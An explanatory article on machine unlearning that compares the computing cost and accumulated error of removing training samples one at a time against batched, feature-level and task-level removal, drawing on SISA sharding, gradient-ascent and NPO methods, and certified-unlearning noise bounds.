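# Unlearning training samples one at a time: computing cost, accumulated performance loss, and batch, feature-level and task-level alternatives

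## What is machine unlearning, and how much can be removed at a time?

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Many researchers think that right covers models trained on the data as well as the data itself, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still disputed. Other motives have since emerged. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) divides the motives into access revocation, where the owner of private or copyrighted material withdraws it, and model correction, where a developer wants to remove something false, outdated or dangerous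 from a model.

Suppose a company trains a language model on its users' emails to suggest how a message might continue. Each email is one training sample. A user closes her account and asks the company to erase her emails. Later, a hundred users leave in the same month. Then someone discovers that a private phone number appears in thousands of messages, in signatures and quoted replies. Most of those messages were written by people who don't intend to leave.

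The forget set is the data whose influence must be removed; when the single user leaves, it consists of her emails. The retain set is the rest of the training data, though researchers also use the name for whatever sample of it they have available. The standard of success is the retrained reference, the model the company would have got by training from scratch without the forget set. In symbols, if $D$ is the training data, $D_f$ the forget set and $A$ the training procedure, then the retain set is $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ and the retrained reference is $A(D_r)$.

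### Why deleting a record leaves the model unchanged

Deleting the emails from the company's servers is quick but doesn't change the model. Training used each email to make small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and no weight belongs to any one email. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why nobody can simply subtract those adjustments. There is no efficient way to measure what a single sample contributed to the weights of a large network. Training takes the samples in small random batches, and each update starts from the weights that earlier updates left, so an early email affects what the model learns from every later one. Training can also end at many different sets of weights of similar quality, so a model trained without the email will differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the email.

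Information that remains in a model's weights is sometimes easy to extract. In one experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two small language models on emails from the energy company Enron, 2,000 of which contained a phone number they wanted to recover. They then prompted each model with the text before the number. Llama-3.2-1B completed 33.5% of the numbers correctly when the email had occurred once in the training data and 73.6% when it had occurred five times. Qwen-2.5-1.5B completed 44.8% and 94.4%.

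A model's original training on web text leaves fainter traces of this kind. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested Pythia-6.9b on 483 personal details from its training text, and the model reproduced 13.6% of them verbatim, including nearly a fifth of the email addresses but only 3 to 5% of the phone numbers. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a detail appears is a poor predictor of whether a model memorizes it. The phone number in thousands of messages is still a good candidate for memorization, but the company would have to check whether the model reproduces it.

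### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

Exact unlearning means that the result has the same distribution as the retrained reference. Training is random, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Exactness therefore requires every possible model to be as probable as it would have been had the company never trained on the emails. Retraining from scratch meets this requirement trivially. Bourtoule and colleagues meet it with less computation by training separate sub-models on separate parts of the data, so that a deletion affects only one of them. Even exact unlearning may remove less than a departing user expects, because models generalize. Bogen and colleagues stress that a model retrained without certain data may still produce output that resembles it. If her colleagues write much as she did, the retrained reference will continue to finish sentences in her style.

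Approximate unlearning changes the existing model's weights using less computation than retraining, and produces a model that only resembles the retrained one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define the general goal as keeping the distance between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models, measured in their weights or their behaviour, below a tolerance $\tau$. Almost nobody can check this directly on a large language model, because retraining is typically treated as computationally infeasible, as in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026). Experimenters instead use substitute measures, such as how often the model still answers questions about the forget set and how well it does on general benchmarks. Yoon and colleagues object that many evaluations no longer compare the result with a retrained model and count any failure to answer as success. A model that refuses every question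 about the departed user would then score perfectly, although a retrained model would guess and sometimes be right.

Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof attached. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020), Guo, Goldstein and colleagues require of a removal procedure $M$ that, for every training set $D$, every sample $x$ in it and every set $T$ of possible models,

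$$e^{-\epsilon} \;\le\; \frac{P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big)}{P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big)} \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}.$$

The numerator is the probability of ending up with a model in $T$ after learning $x$ and removing it, and the denominator is the probability of the same outcome for a model that never saw $x$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first can exceed the second by at most about 10.5%, so someone who inspects the weights can learn very little about whether $x$ was ever there. A looser version adds a small allowance $\delta$ for cases in which the bound fails. The procedure uses the slope and curvature of the loss to compute a single corrective step, which brings the weights close to those that retraining would give. The small remaining error could still reveal the deleted sample, so the procedure also adds random noise to the loss during the original training to mask that error. The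 proof covers linear models such as logistic regression, but it does not extend to the email model, which is a deep network.

### Removal, utility and cost

An unlearning method has to remove the influence of the forget set, preserve the model's utility (its performance on everything it was not asked to forget) and use much less computation than retraining. Meeting any two of these requirements is easy, but meeting all three is hard. Retraining removes the data and preserves utility, but takes the most computation. Making a model answer "I don't know" to every question takes little computation and stops it revealing the emails, but leaves it useless. Leaving the model alone takes no computation and preserves utility, but removes nothing. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that most methods for language models still sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness.

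Gradient ascent is the simplest attempt. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss, which for a language model means raising the probability it gives to the training text. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to minimize as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

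where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the opening of an email, $y$ for its continuation, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability the model gives to that continuation. The trouble lies in the logarithm. As the probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so there is always more to gain by pushing further, and in a simple classifier a sample that the model has already forgotten goes on pushing with undiminished force. The retrained reference would still give the departed user's sentences some modest probability. Gradient ascent drives straight past that point, which is over-unlearning. When Zhang and colleagues used it alone on a language model, utility soon dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish, an outcome they call catastrophic collapse.

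Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), multiplies each email's contribution to the update by a factor that compares the email's current probability with its probability before unlearning began. The factor starts at one and falls towards zero as the email becomes improbable, so emails that the model has already forgotten have little effect on the update. For logistic regression, they proved that the model drifts from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The drift is therefore far slower, though it does not stop. Yoon and colleagues point out that neither method guarantees a result close to the retrained reference.

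Most methods also add a retain-set penalty. One term of the loss lowers the model's performance on the forget set, another penalizes the model for getting worse on the retain set, and the developer chooses their relative weights. On TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget some of 200 invented authors, Zhang and colleagues found that only NPO with this penalty could make the model forget a tenth of the authors convincingly while keeping most of the model's utility. Increasing the penalty's weight improved forgetting up to a point, perhaps because the penalty helped the model keep producing well-formed answers with the wrong facts, but increasing it further made forgetting worse again.

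The penalty requires data, but the company may no longer have its full training set or the right to use it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a common substitute, which mixes general text with text on subjects close to those in the forget set. *SHRED* (Hu and Rostami, 2026) doesn't need a retain set. It suppresses only the least predictable words of each forget text and uses the remaining words to keep the model stable.

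### Units and schedules

The example so far has been removing a set of emails, but the unit of removal can vary. The smallest unit is a single sample, which here is one email. The next is a group of samples, such as all the emails of one user or of a hundred users. So even if only the woman leaves, the company can remove her emails one at a time or all together.

Neither unit suits the phone number, because deleting thousands of messages to remove ten digits would also remove everything else the model learned from them. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) propose removing input features or labels instead. An input feature is one attribute of the data, like a column in a table or a word in an email, and a label is the answer the model should learn to give. The company would replace the number with random digits everywhere and estimate how the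 weights would have differed if the model had learned from the changed text. In a language model, each word is a label when the model has to predict it and a feature when it helps predict the next word, so the company has to replace the number in both roles. Success is now measured against a model trained on all the emails, with the number blanked out.

In a model that sorts things into classes, the unit removed can be a whole class. If the company also had a model that files incoming mail into folders, it might want to remove the folder for medical correspondence. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of face recognition, where each class is one person, so removing a user means removing a class.

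The largest unit is a task or a body of knowledge. The company might want its model to lose everything it learned about an abandoned merger, including what it could infer from emails that never mention the deal. Nobody can list those samples, since a fact appears in many wordings and implies other facts. The scope of forgetting is also unclear. Liu asks whether a model that forgets Joe Biden must also forget the colour of his cat. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set in effect defines this scope, since whatever the model must keep limits what it should forget. Yoon and colleagues would not call this machine unlearning, because without a precisely specified forget set there is no retrained reference, and success depends on a policy about what the model should say. Much of the literature uses the term more broadly, but their objection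 matters when comparing units, because a method that removes a topic with little computation may have met an easier standard than one that removes listed emails.

The company also has to choose when to process deletion requests. In sequential unlearning, it handles each request as it comes, starting from the model produced by the previous step. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, write this as $M_i = U(M_{i-1}, D_f^{(i)})$, where $U$ is the unlearning procedure, $D_f^{(i)}$ the $i$-th forget set and $M_i$ the model after $i$ requests. In batch unlearning, the company collects requests for as long as the law allows, then applies $U$ once to the original model and the combined forget set. Both methods have the same reference, a model retrained without any of the deleted data, but in sequential unlearning the errors from each step carry over into later ones. Retraining can also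 be done in batches. Liu suggests that providers who already retrain their models periodically could satisfy all the requests since the last run at once.

Every unit can go with either schedule:

| What the company removes | Sequentially | In a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | One update for each of the hundred departures | One update for all hundred together |
| Phone numbers | One update whenever someone complains about a number | One update for a month's worth of numbers |
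| Bodies of knowledge | The merger now, another topic next year | Both topics in one operation |

Sample-by-sample unlearning removes data in the smallest units, one after another, and has a poor reputation. When a leak affects many samples, Nguyen and colleagues consider it imprudent to unlearn them one by one because repeated retraining takes a lot of computation. They add that unlearning too many items can reduce a model's performance regardless of the method used, and conclude that features and labels need their own unlearning methods.

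That argument combines two different kinds of loss. The first comes from having less data. Removing ten thousand emails lowers the performance of the retrained reference just as much as that of the unlearned model. Batching cannot avoid this loss, but choosing a unit of removal that leaves more of the data in place can. The second is damage from the unlearning procedure, which the reference does not share. The removal schedule can affect only this second kind of loss.

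The evidence on that damage conflicts. Xu and colleagues saw a language model's performance fall steeply after only 25 sequential requests under plain gradient ascent, while Hu and Rostami report stable utility after many sequential runs of their method. The claim to test is that removing samples one at a time takes too much computing and gradually degrades the model's performance, and that a company would do better to change the unit of removal, the schedule or both.

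## What does it cost to process deletion requests one by one?

Retraining the whole model after each request is the most computationally intensive way to honour deletion requests. Suppose a company has trained a model on a million emails, and a hundred people each ask it to remove one. Retraining after every request means training on almost a hundred million emails in all. If the company waits for the hundredth request and retrains once, it trains on just under a million. Both schedules remove the emails' influence exactly, so the only benefit of the other 99 runs is that the company meets the earlier requests sooner.

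Bourtoule and colleagues also measure the computation needed for unlearning by counting the samples a model must be retrained on. Training time depends on hardware and software, but they confirmed on three small datasets that it grows in proportion to the number of samples.

### Sharding and slicing

Their method of exact unlearning with separate sub-models is called SISA training, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The company has to adopt it before it trains its model:

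1. The company shuffles the emails and divides them into equal shards.
2. It trains a separate sub-model on each shard. No gradients or weights pass between sub-models, so an email in shard 7 can influence only sub-model 7.
3. It divides each shard into slices. It trains the sub-model on the first slice and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights), then continues on the first two slices and saves another, and so on until the sub-model has seen the whole shard.
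4. To answer a query, it runs every sub-model and takes a majority vote.

Suppose someone asks the company to delete an email in slice 3 of shard 7. The company removes the email, reloads the checkpoint from just before slice 3 and retrains that shard's sub-model from there. The other sub-models stay as they are. None of the weights in the new system depend on the deleted email, so the unlearning is exact.

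Slicing saves less than a third of a sub-model's retraining on average. Although the average deletion falls in the middle of a shard, the company has to repeat the later stages of training, which are the longest because each stage covers all the slices so far. With $R$ slices, the average deletion requires $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$ of the sub-model's full training. Twenty slices make a deletion 1.46 times faster on average, and no number of slices can make it more than 1.5 times faster. Slicing also takes disk space, since 20 shards of 50 slices each require a thousand checkpoints. Bourtoule and colleagues consider this a good trade because storage is much cheaper than time on a graphics processor (GPU).

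### The cost of K requests

Sharding saves far more. Let $N$ be the number of samples, $S$ the number of shards and $K$ the number of requests. Each request removes one sample, which is equally likely to be in any shard. The first request means retraining one sub-model on $N/S - 1$ samples. By the time of the $i$-th request, the earlier ones have removed an average of $(i-1)/S$ samples from the shard it hits, so that shard is slightly smaller. Adding up the expected costs gives

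$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{seq}}] = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{N}{S} - 1 - \frac{i-1}{S}\right) = K\left(\frac{N}{S} - 1\right) - \frac{K(K-1)}{2S} \approx \frac{KN}{S}.$$

The approximation holds as long as the company deletes only a small part of its data.

In a batch, the company retrains each affected sub-model once, however many deletions hit it. A given shard escapes one request with probability $1 - 1/S$, and escapes all $K$ with probability $(1 - 1/S)^K$. The expected cost is therefore

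$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{batch}}] = N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K\right) - K,$$

where the last term subtracts the deleted samples themselves. With 20 shards and no slicing, the costs come out as follows, in multiples of $N$:

| Requests | Full retraining, one by one | Full retraining, one batch | 20 shards, one by one | 20 shards, one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
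| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 60 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 |

Batching ten requests saves little, because they hit about eight different shards on average and the batch avoids only about two retrainings. A hundred requests hit each shard about five times, so handling them together cuts the computation to a fifth. But the batch then takes as much computation as retraining one ordinary model on all the data, so sharding no longer saves anything. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three requests per shard, which is 60 requests here.

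If a company processes deletion requests one by one, sharding takes one-twentieth of the compute of fully retraining the model after each request, for any realistic number of requests. But after the twentieth request, sharding has used more compute in total than a single full retraining would. A company that receives hundreds of requests a month, and has a month to answer them, would do better to wait and retrain an ordinary, unsharded model once, provided it has the resources to retrain at all.

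The measured speed-ups fit the formula fairly well. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed a batch of 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and a batch of 18 on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Sharding alone should make these about 3.0 and 1.7 times faster, and slicing explains most of the difference. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

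On ImageNet, a much harder dataset with a thousand image classes, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36×. The correct class was also among the system's five best guesses 19.45 percentage points less often, because each sub-model had seen too few examples of each class. In a test with ten shards and a hundred classes, starting every sub-model from a model already trained on public images reduced the accuracy loss to under one percentage point. This helps only if nobody asks for the public images to be deleted, because they influence every sub-model.

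### When a deletion touches every shard

The formulas assume that requests arrive at random and that each concerns a single sample. If the company knows who is likely to leave, it can reduce retraining by grouping those people's data in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a service in three countries with different rates of deletion. Grouping the data by how likely it was to be deleted reduced the expected retraining, while accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that such grouping could make a model less fair, since the people it treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw their data.

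They also argue that real requests are rare enough to make sharding worthwhile, at about one per million samples, based on Google's experience with requests to remove search results. But the proportion of work that sharding saves depends on the number of requests and shards, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. At that rate, a company with ten million emails would get 10 requests, and one with a billion would get 1,000. The larger company would need many more shards to save the same proportion, which is feasible only if each shard still holds enough data to train a decent sub-model.

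A single request can also involve many samples. Warnecke and colleagues calculated the probability that $n$ changed samples, scattered at random, touch every one of $S$ shards:

$$p(n) = \sum_{i=0}^{S} (-1)^i \binom{S}{i}\left(1 - \frac{i}{S}\right)^n.$$

With 20 shards, 150 randomly distributed samples have about a 99% chance of reaching every shard, whatever the size of the dataset. Deleting them would then require the company to retrain everything. This would probably happen if a user with 150 emails requested deletion and the company had shuffled its emails individually. The company could avoid the problem by keeping all of a user's emails in one shard. That wouldn't work for the phone number, because so many different people's messages contain it.

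Warnecke and colleagues tested a similar case by inserting a phone number into the text of *Alice in Wonderland*, so that between 200 and 2,000 training samples contained it. Sharding took as long as retraining from scratch.

### Fixed and variable costs

Approximate methods avoid retraining, but they have costs of their own. Some are fixed: the company has to load the model, test it for general damage and put the new weights on its servers, whether it has removed one email or a thousand. Other costs grow with the number of samples removed, such as computing a gradient for each. If an update has a fixed cost $F$ and a further cost $v$ for each sample, then $K$ single-sample requests cost

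$$K(F + v) \text{ one by one, and } F + Kv \text{ in a batch.}$$

Batching therefore saves $(K-1)F$. It is worth a great deal when the fixed cost is high and almost nothing when it is low.

The simplest update that Warnecke and colleagues propose has almost no fixed computation. It uses only the gradients of the changed samples, so splitting the work into ten updates requires no more gradient calculations than doing it all at once. But the company still has to choose the step size and check that it has removed enough. If it repeats that search for every request, the search adds a fixed amount of computation each time.

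By contrast, *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an update that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the whole retain set in a single step. This takes one pass over all the training data, regardless of how many samples the company wants to remove. On a small image classifier, removing 5% of the training images took 13 seconds, while retraining took 414. Removing one image would also take about 13 seconds, so 32 single requests would take about as long as a full retraining, while a batch of 32 would still take about 13 seconds.

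Many methods fall between these extremes because they use only part of the retain set. Methods that add a retain-set penalty, for example, usually draw a few retained samples at each training step. Their total computation depends on the number of steps, so batching saves little unless the batch needs fewer steps than the separate requests would in total.

Curvature-based corrections like that of Guo and colleagues multiply the gradients of the removed samples by the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Inverting the Hessian is the clearest example of a large computation that is needed however few samples are removed. In one experiment by Warnecke and colleagues, it took about 90% of the running time. Splitting one such update into ten took ten times as long, because each step needed a new Hessian, but the smaller steps came closer to the retrained reference model.

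The company could compute the inverse once and reuse it. Each later request would need only one multiplication, and for a linear model with about 2,000 weights the whole update takes less than a second. Warnecke and colleagues note that reusing the inverse makes the approximation less accurate. The stored inverse describes the original model and data, and every deletion changes both, so it becomes a little more out of date with each request. A company could recompute it after every hundred deletions, for example, which would spread most of the computation over those requests and limit the error.

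This works only for small models, because a Hessian has as many entries as the square of the number of weights, or about 11 trillion for the network of 3.3 million weights in the *Alice* experiment. For that network, Warnecke and colleagues estimated the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradients directly, without building the Hessian, and the update took less than 30 seconds. But the estimate is specific to one set of gradients, so each later request needs a new one. Requests in the same batch can share an estimate, because the company can add their gradients together first.

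Memory sometimes limits how many samples can be unlearned in one batch. Warnecke and colleagues had to correct thousands of mislabelled images in groups of 512.

Approximation can even take longer than retraining. Liu and colleagues also timed a method that replaces the Hessian with a related table, the Fisher information matrix. It took 1,294 seconds on the classifier that retrains in 414, and 3,078 seconds on a larger network that retrains in 424. For those models, anyone with access to the training data could have got an exact result sooner by retraining.

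Some costs also rise as deletion requests accumulate. FIT, a method by Xu and colleagues, compares each new request with everything it has already removed, to avoid unlearning the same text repeatedly. The list of removed text grows with every request. Some certified methods need more computation for each successive deletion.

### Where computing is the obstacle

Retraining a small model is often fast enough to be practical. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) compares several methods on a single consumer graphics card. Gradient ascent took 5.4 minutes, ordinary further training on the retain set took 12.4 and full retraining took 70.1. Thirteen separate runs of gradient ascent would take about as long as one exact retraining. A company with a model of this size could collect requests during the day and retrain overnight. It would have little reason to accept the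 errors of an approximate method unless it had lost its training data or had to respond within minutes.

For large language models, by contrast, full retraining is usually impractical, and Xu and colleagues think SISA also requires too much computation. With 20 shards, each deletion request would still require a twentieth of the original training, and every query would have to go through 20 models. Voting also works poorly for generating text. In the *Alice* experiment, each sub-model produced its own continuation, and combining them by majority vote made the predictions inaccurate.

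A few gradient steps, on the other hand, take very little computation. Suppose the email model was originally trained on a million emails, going through them three times. An update of 40 steps with eight emails each would process 320 emails, about a nine-thousandth of the original three million. The difference grows with the size of the original training set, because the update stays the same size.

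Recent measurements confirm that such updates take minutes. *CURaTE* (2026) reports the average time for each stage in a sequence of deletions from a language model. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) covers the whole process, from choosing the samples to unlearn to auditing the result. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) compares training Llama-3-8B with editing its weights directly, on one data-centre GPU. For comparison, *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) gives the time per request for an image generator.

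| Source | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *CURaTE* | Gradient ascent | 3.3 minutes |
| | Gradient ascent with a retain-set penalty | 3.8 minutes |
| | NPO | 4.2 minutes |
| *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* | Choosing samples | 26 seconds on average |
| | Updating the model, including setup and saving | 5.7 to 6.9 minutes |
| | Full audit | 63 to 83 minutes |
| *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* | Slowest training method | Up to 40 minutes |
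| | Direct edit | 21 seconds |
| *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* | 40 training steps, including loading and saving | 3.7 minutes |

The models, hardware and amounts of data differ, so the table is a poor guide to which method is fastest, but it does show roughly how long a request takes. At about six minutes each, a hundred requests would keep one machine busy for ten hours. That is a small amount of computing for a company with a month to respond, so the claim that sample-by-sample unlearning takes too much computing does not hold in this case.

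The retain-set penalty also adds little computing time, only 17% on top of gradient ascent. Memory can matter more than time. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues found that ALKN, another method for sequential requests, needed more than three times as much GPU memory as FIT, which updates only a quarter of the layers at each step. They ran FIT on one GPU and some of the heavier methods on two.

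The timings in *CURaTE* exclude the search for good settings, and those in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* exclude preparing the text that the training methods need. Trying five learning rates for every request would multiply the training time by five. But if one setting works for the whole sequence of requests, the company has to find it only once.

Checking an unlearning update can take far longer than making it. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* uses an audit that generates around 5,000 answers per request to test whether the model might still reveal the deleted information by other routes. The audit runs offline, so it need not delay the update, but auditing a hundred requests would take about five days. Batching would save only part of that time, because the company could test the model's general abilities once for the whole batch but would presumably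 still have to ask about each deleted item.

A busy service would also be limited by time, because sequential updates have to wait for one another. At 5.7 to 6.9 minutes per update, a model can process about 210 to 250 requests a day. Adding machines helps only if they make each update faster, whereas SISA can retrain several sub-models at the same time. Beyond that rate, the company has to group requests or stop changing the weights for each one, as *CURaTE* proposes. Its method stores each request in 0.04 seconds and refuses later questions related to it, but the deleted data's influence stays in the weights.

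## What can be proved about errors over a long sequence of deletions?

For simple models, researchers can prove whether errors accumulate as sequential unlearning carries them from one update to the next. Suppose the company's program for filing incoming mail is a logistic regression, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. If training penalizes large weights, the loss is strongly convex, so it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Retraining without a deleted email leads to the lowest point of a slightly different bowl, so the distance between an unlearned model and the retrained model is well defined.

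### Why certified methods add noise

Even a small remaining error can reveal a deleted email. Suppose a rare surname occurs in only one email. The penalty keeps the surname's weight at zero unless the company trained on that email. If an update shrinks the weight from 0.4 to 0.0001, anyone who can read the weights can still tell that the company trained on it. Guo and colleagues use a similar example. To hide this, the company adds enough noise to the weights that a value of 0.0001 could easily be chance, and compares the result with a retrained model that has the same amount of noise.

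Let $X$ be the unlearned model and $Y$ the retrained one, both with noise. The looser form of certified unlearning, with the allowance $\delta$, requires them to be $(\epsilon, \delta)$-indistinguishable, which means that for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[X \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[Y \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[Y \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[X \in S] + \delta.$$

This means no test of the weights can come out positive much more often for one model than for the other. Ignoring $\delta$, someone who starts with even odds that the message was in the training data can become at most 62% sure if $\epsilon$ is 0.5, and 73% sure if $\epsilon$ is 1.

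The noise has to be in proportion to the error it hides. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, use a simple rule for this. If the unlearned weights are within a distance $\tau$ of the retrained ones, it is enough to add normally distributed noise to each weight with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{2\tau\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\epsilon}.$$

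With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $\sigma$ is about 10.5 times $\tau$. Adding enough noise would certify even a useless update, so a certificate is of little use without a limit on how much worse the model's predictions become.

A guarantee for one deletion assumes that the update starts from a properly trained model, but the next update starts from weights that are already slightly wrong. If every update adds an error of $\tau$ and nothing corrects it, the model could be $100\tau$ from the retrained reference after a hundred deletions, and noise chosen for an error of $\tau$ would be a hundred times too weak.

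### An allowance for accumulated error

Guo's method keeps a running total of the error as it accumulates over deletions. The error is measured by the gradient residual, the slope of the loss on the remaining data at the updated weights. This slope is zero at the minimum, so a nonzero slope means the update did not reach the minimum. Each corrective step removes only the deleted sample's influence on the weights and does not correct any slope left by earlier steps. If one removal leaves a residual of at most $r$, then $T$ removals can leave up to $Tr$.

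The company sets the amount of noise during the original training, and that noise can hide only a limited residual. After each deletion, the procedure adds a bound on the new residual to a running total. Once the total exceeds $\sigma\epsilon/c$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the training loss and $c = \sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$, the company retrains from scratch with fresh noise. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the limit is about $0.23\sigma$. The company can allow more deletions between retrainings by adding more noise or penalizing large weights more heavily, but either can make the model less accurate.

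Guo and colleagues tested this trade-off on a million photographs of ten kinds of scene, using a linear model on top of a network trained on public images. An ordinary model classified 88.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 83.3% for a model that allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, so 10,000 would take 80 minutes, and retraining at the end would add about two minutes. The full loss of 5.3 percentage points occurs before anyone requests a deletion, rather than building up with each request.

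The procedure also retrains earlier than it needs to. In a test on handwritten digits, the true residual was far below even the tightest bound the company could compute. Oddly shaped digits would probably use up the allowance fastest, since removing them required the largest corrections. Linear regression with squared error needs no allowance because its loss is quadratic, so one corrective step produces exactly the retrained model.

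### Updates that correct inherited errors

Errors need not add up if each update also corrects the errors left by earlier ones. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) proved this for a simple procedure. After each deletion request, the company starts from the current weights and takes a fixed number of ordinary training steps on all the remaining data. Each step follows the full slope of the loss, including the part that comes from earlier errors, and shortens the distance to the weights with the lowest loss by at least a fixed proportion.

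Let $s$ be the furthest that one deletion can move the lowest point, and $q$ the fraction of the distance that remains after a round of steps. If the model is a distance $e_i$ from its target after request $i$, then after the next request

$$e_{i+1} \le q\,(e_i + s).$$

If the original model is exact and each round halves the distance, the error is at most $0.5s$ after one deletion, $0.75s$ after two and $0.875s$ after three, and it never exceeds $s$. If each round instead multiplies the distance by $q$, the error stays below $qs/(1-q)$, however long the sequence. If the company takes enough steps to bring $q$ down to 0.1, the limit is $s/9$. The distance $s$ is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so it is small for a large dataset.

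This version of the proof lets the company publish weights with noise while keeping a secret copy without noise, from which it starts the next update. The secret copy could reveal deleted emails to anyone who stole it, so users have to trust the company's security. If the company keeps only the published model, each round must also remove the noise from the previous round. The number of steps then grows with the request number $i$, though only as $\log \log i$. It has to grow because the more often the company draws noise, the larger the largest draw is likely to be, and the guarantee must hold for that draw too.

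In practice, the number of steps per request barely grows. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026), the procedure needed 339 steps for the first request and 344 for the fiftieth when applied to a classifier of handwritten digits.

Neel and colleagues call an unlearning method strong if, at a fixed accuracy, the computation per request grows at most logarithmically over the sequence. They call it weak if the computation or the error grows in proportion to the number of requests or some power of it. Guo's method is weak in this sense. It corrects only for the latest deletion, while Neel and colleagues' method keeps optimizing the model on all the remaining data.

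### How many samples a model can lose

Even perfect updates cannot save a model that loses most of its data. In 2021 Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh defined deletion capacity as the largest number of samples that a certified method can remove while

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tilde\theta)\big] - \min_{\theta} R(\theta) \le \gamma,$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the model after unlearning, $R$ its average loss on new data and $\gamma$ the margin that the company will tolerate.

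One way to get a certificate is differential privacy, which means training with enough noise that no small group of samples has a noticeable effect on the model. The company can then leave the model unchanged when a deletion request arrives. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, closed the gap between the known upper and lower limits on how many deletions this approach allows. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) points out that the approach's limits are a reason to develop methods that use the deleted samples.

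Sekhari and colleagues had such a method, but the capacity they could guarantee was inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of weights, so a model with ten thousand times as many weights was guaranteed to handle only a tenth as many deletions. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) removed this dependence on model size for deleted samples that resemble the rest of the data. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) uses the same measure for a method that handles requests as they arrive, and reports a higher capacity than earlier work.

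Sekhari and colleagues defined deletion capacity for a single request. It limits how much data a company can remove in that request, but does not establish whether removing the same samples one at a time would harm the model more.

### Certifying one release or the whole sequence

Publishing a new model after every deletion creates another risk, because someone who saved the earlier weights can compare them with the new ones and look for traces of the deleted data. Shang and colleagues therefore distinguish pointwise certification, which covers each published model on its own, from pathwise certification, which covers the whole sequence. Under the pathwise guarantee, even someone who has every release could hardly tell them from a sequence of retrained models with added noise.

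For a sequence of $T$ releases, the noise rule becomes

$$\sigma = \frac{2\tau\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\epsilon}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{T}$ arises because errors can add up faster than random noise. Suppose the errors in all the releases point in the same direction. Adding the releases together then multiplies the error by $T$ but the noise by only $\sqrt{T}$, because random noise partly cancels out. Each release therefore needs $\sqrt{T}$ times as much noise to hide the error. For a hundred deletions, that is ten times as much, or $105\tau$ instead of $10.5\tau$. The company can avoid the extra noise by making $\tau$ ten times smaller, which takes more computation.

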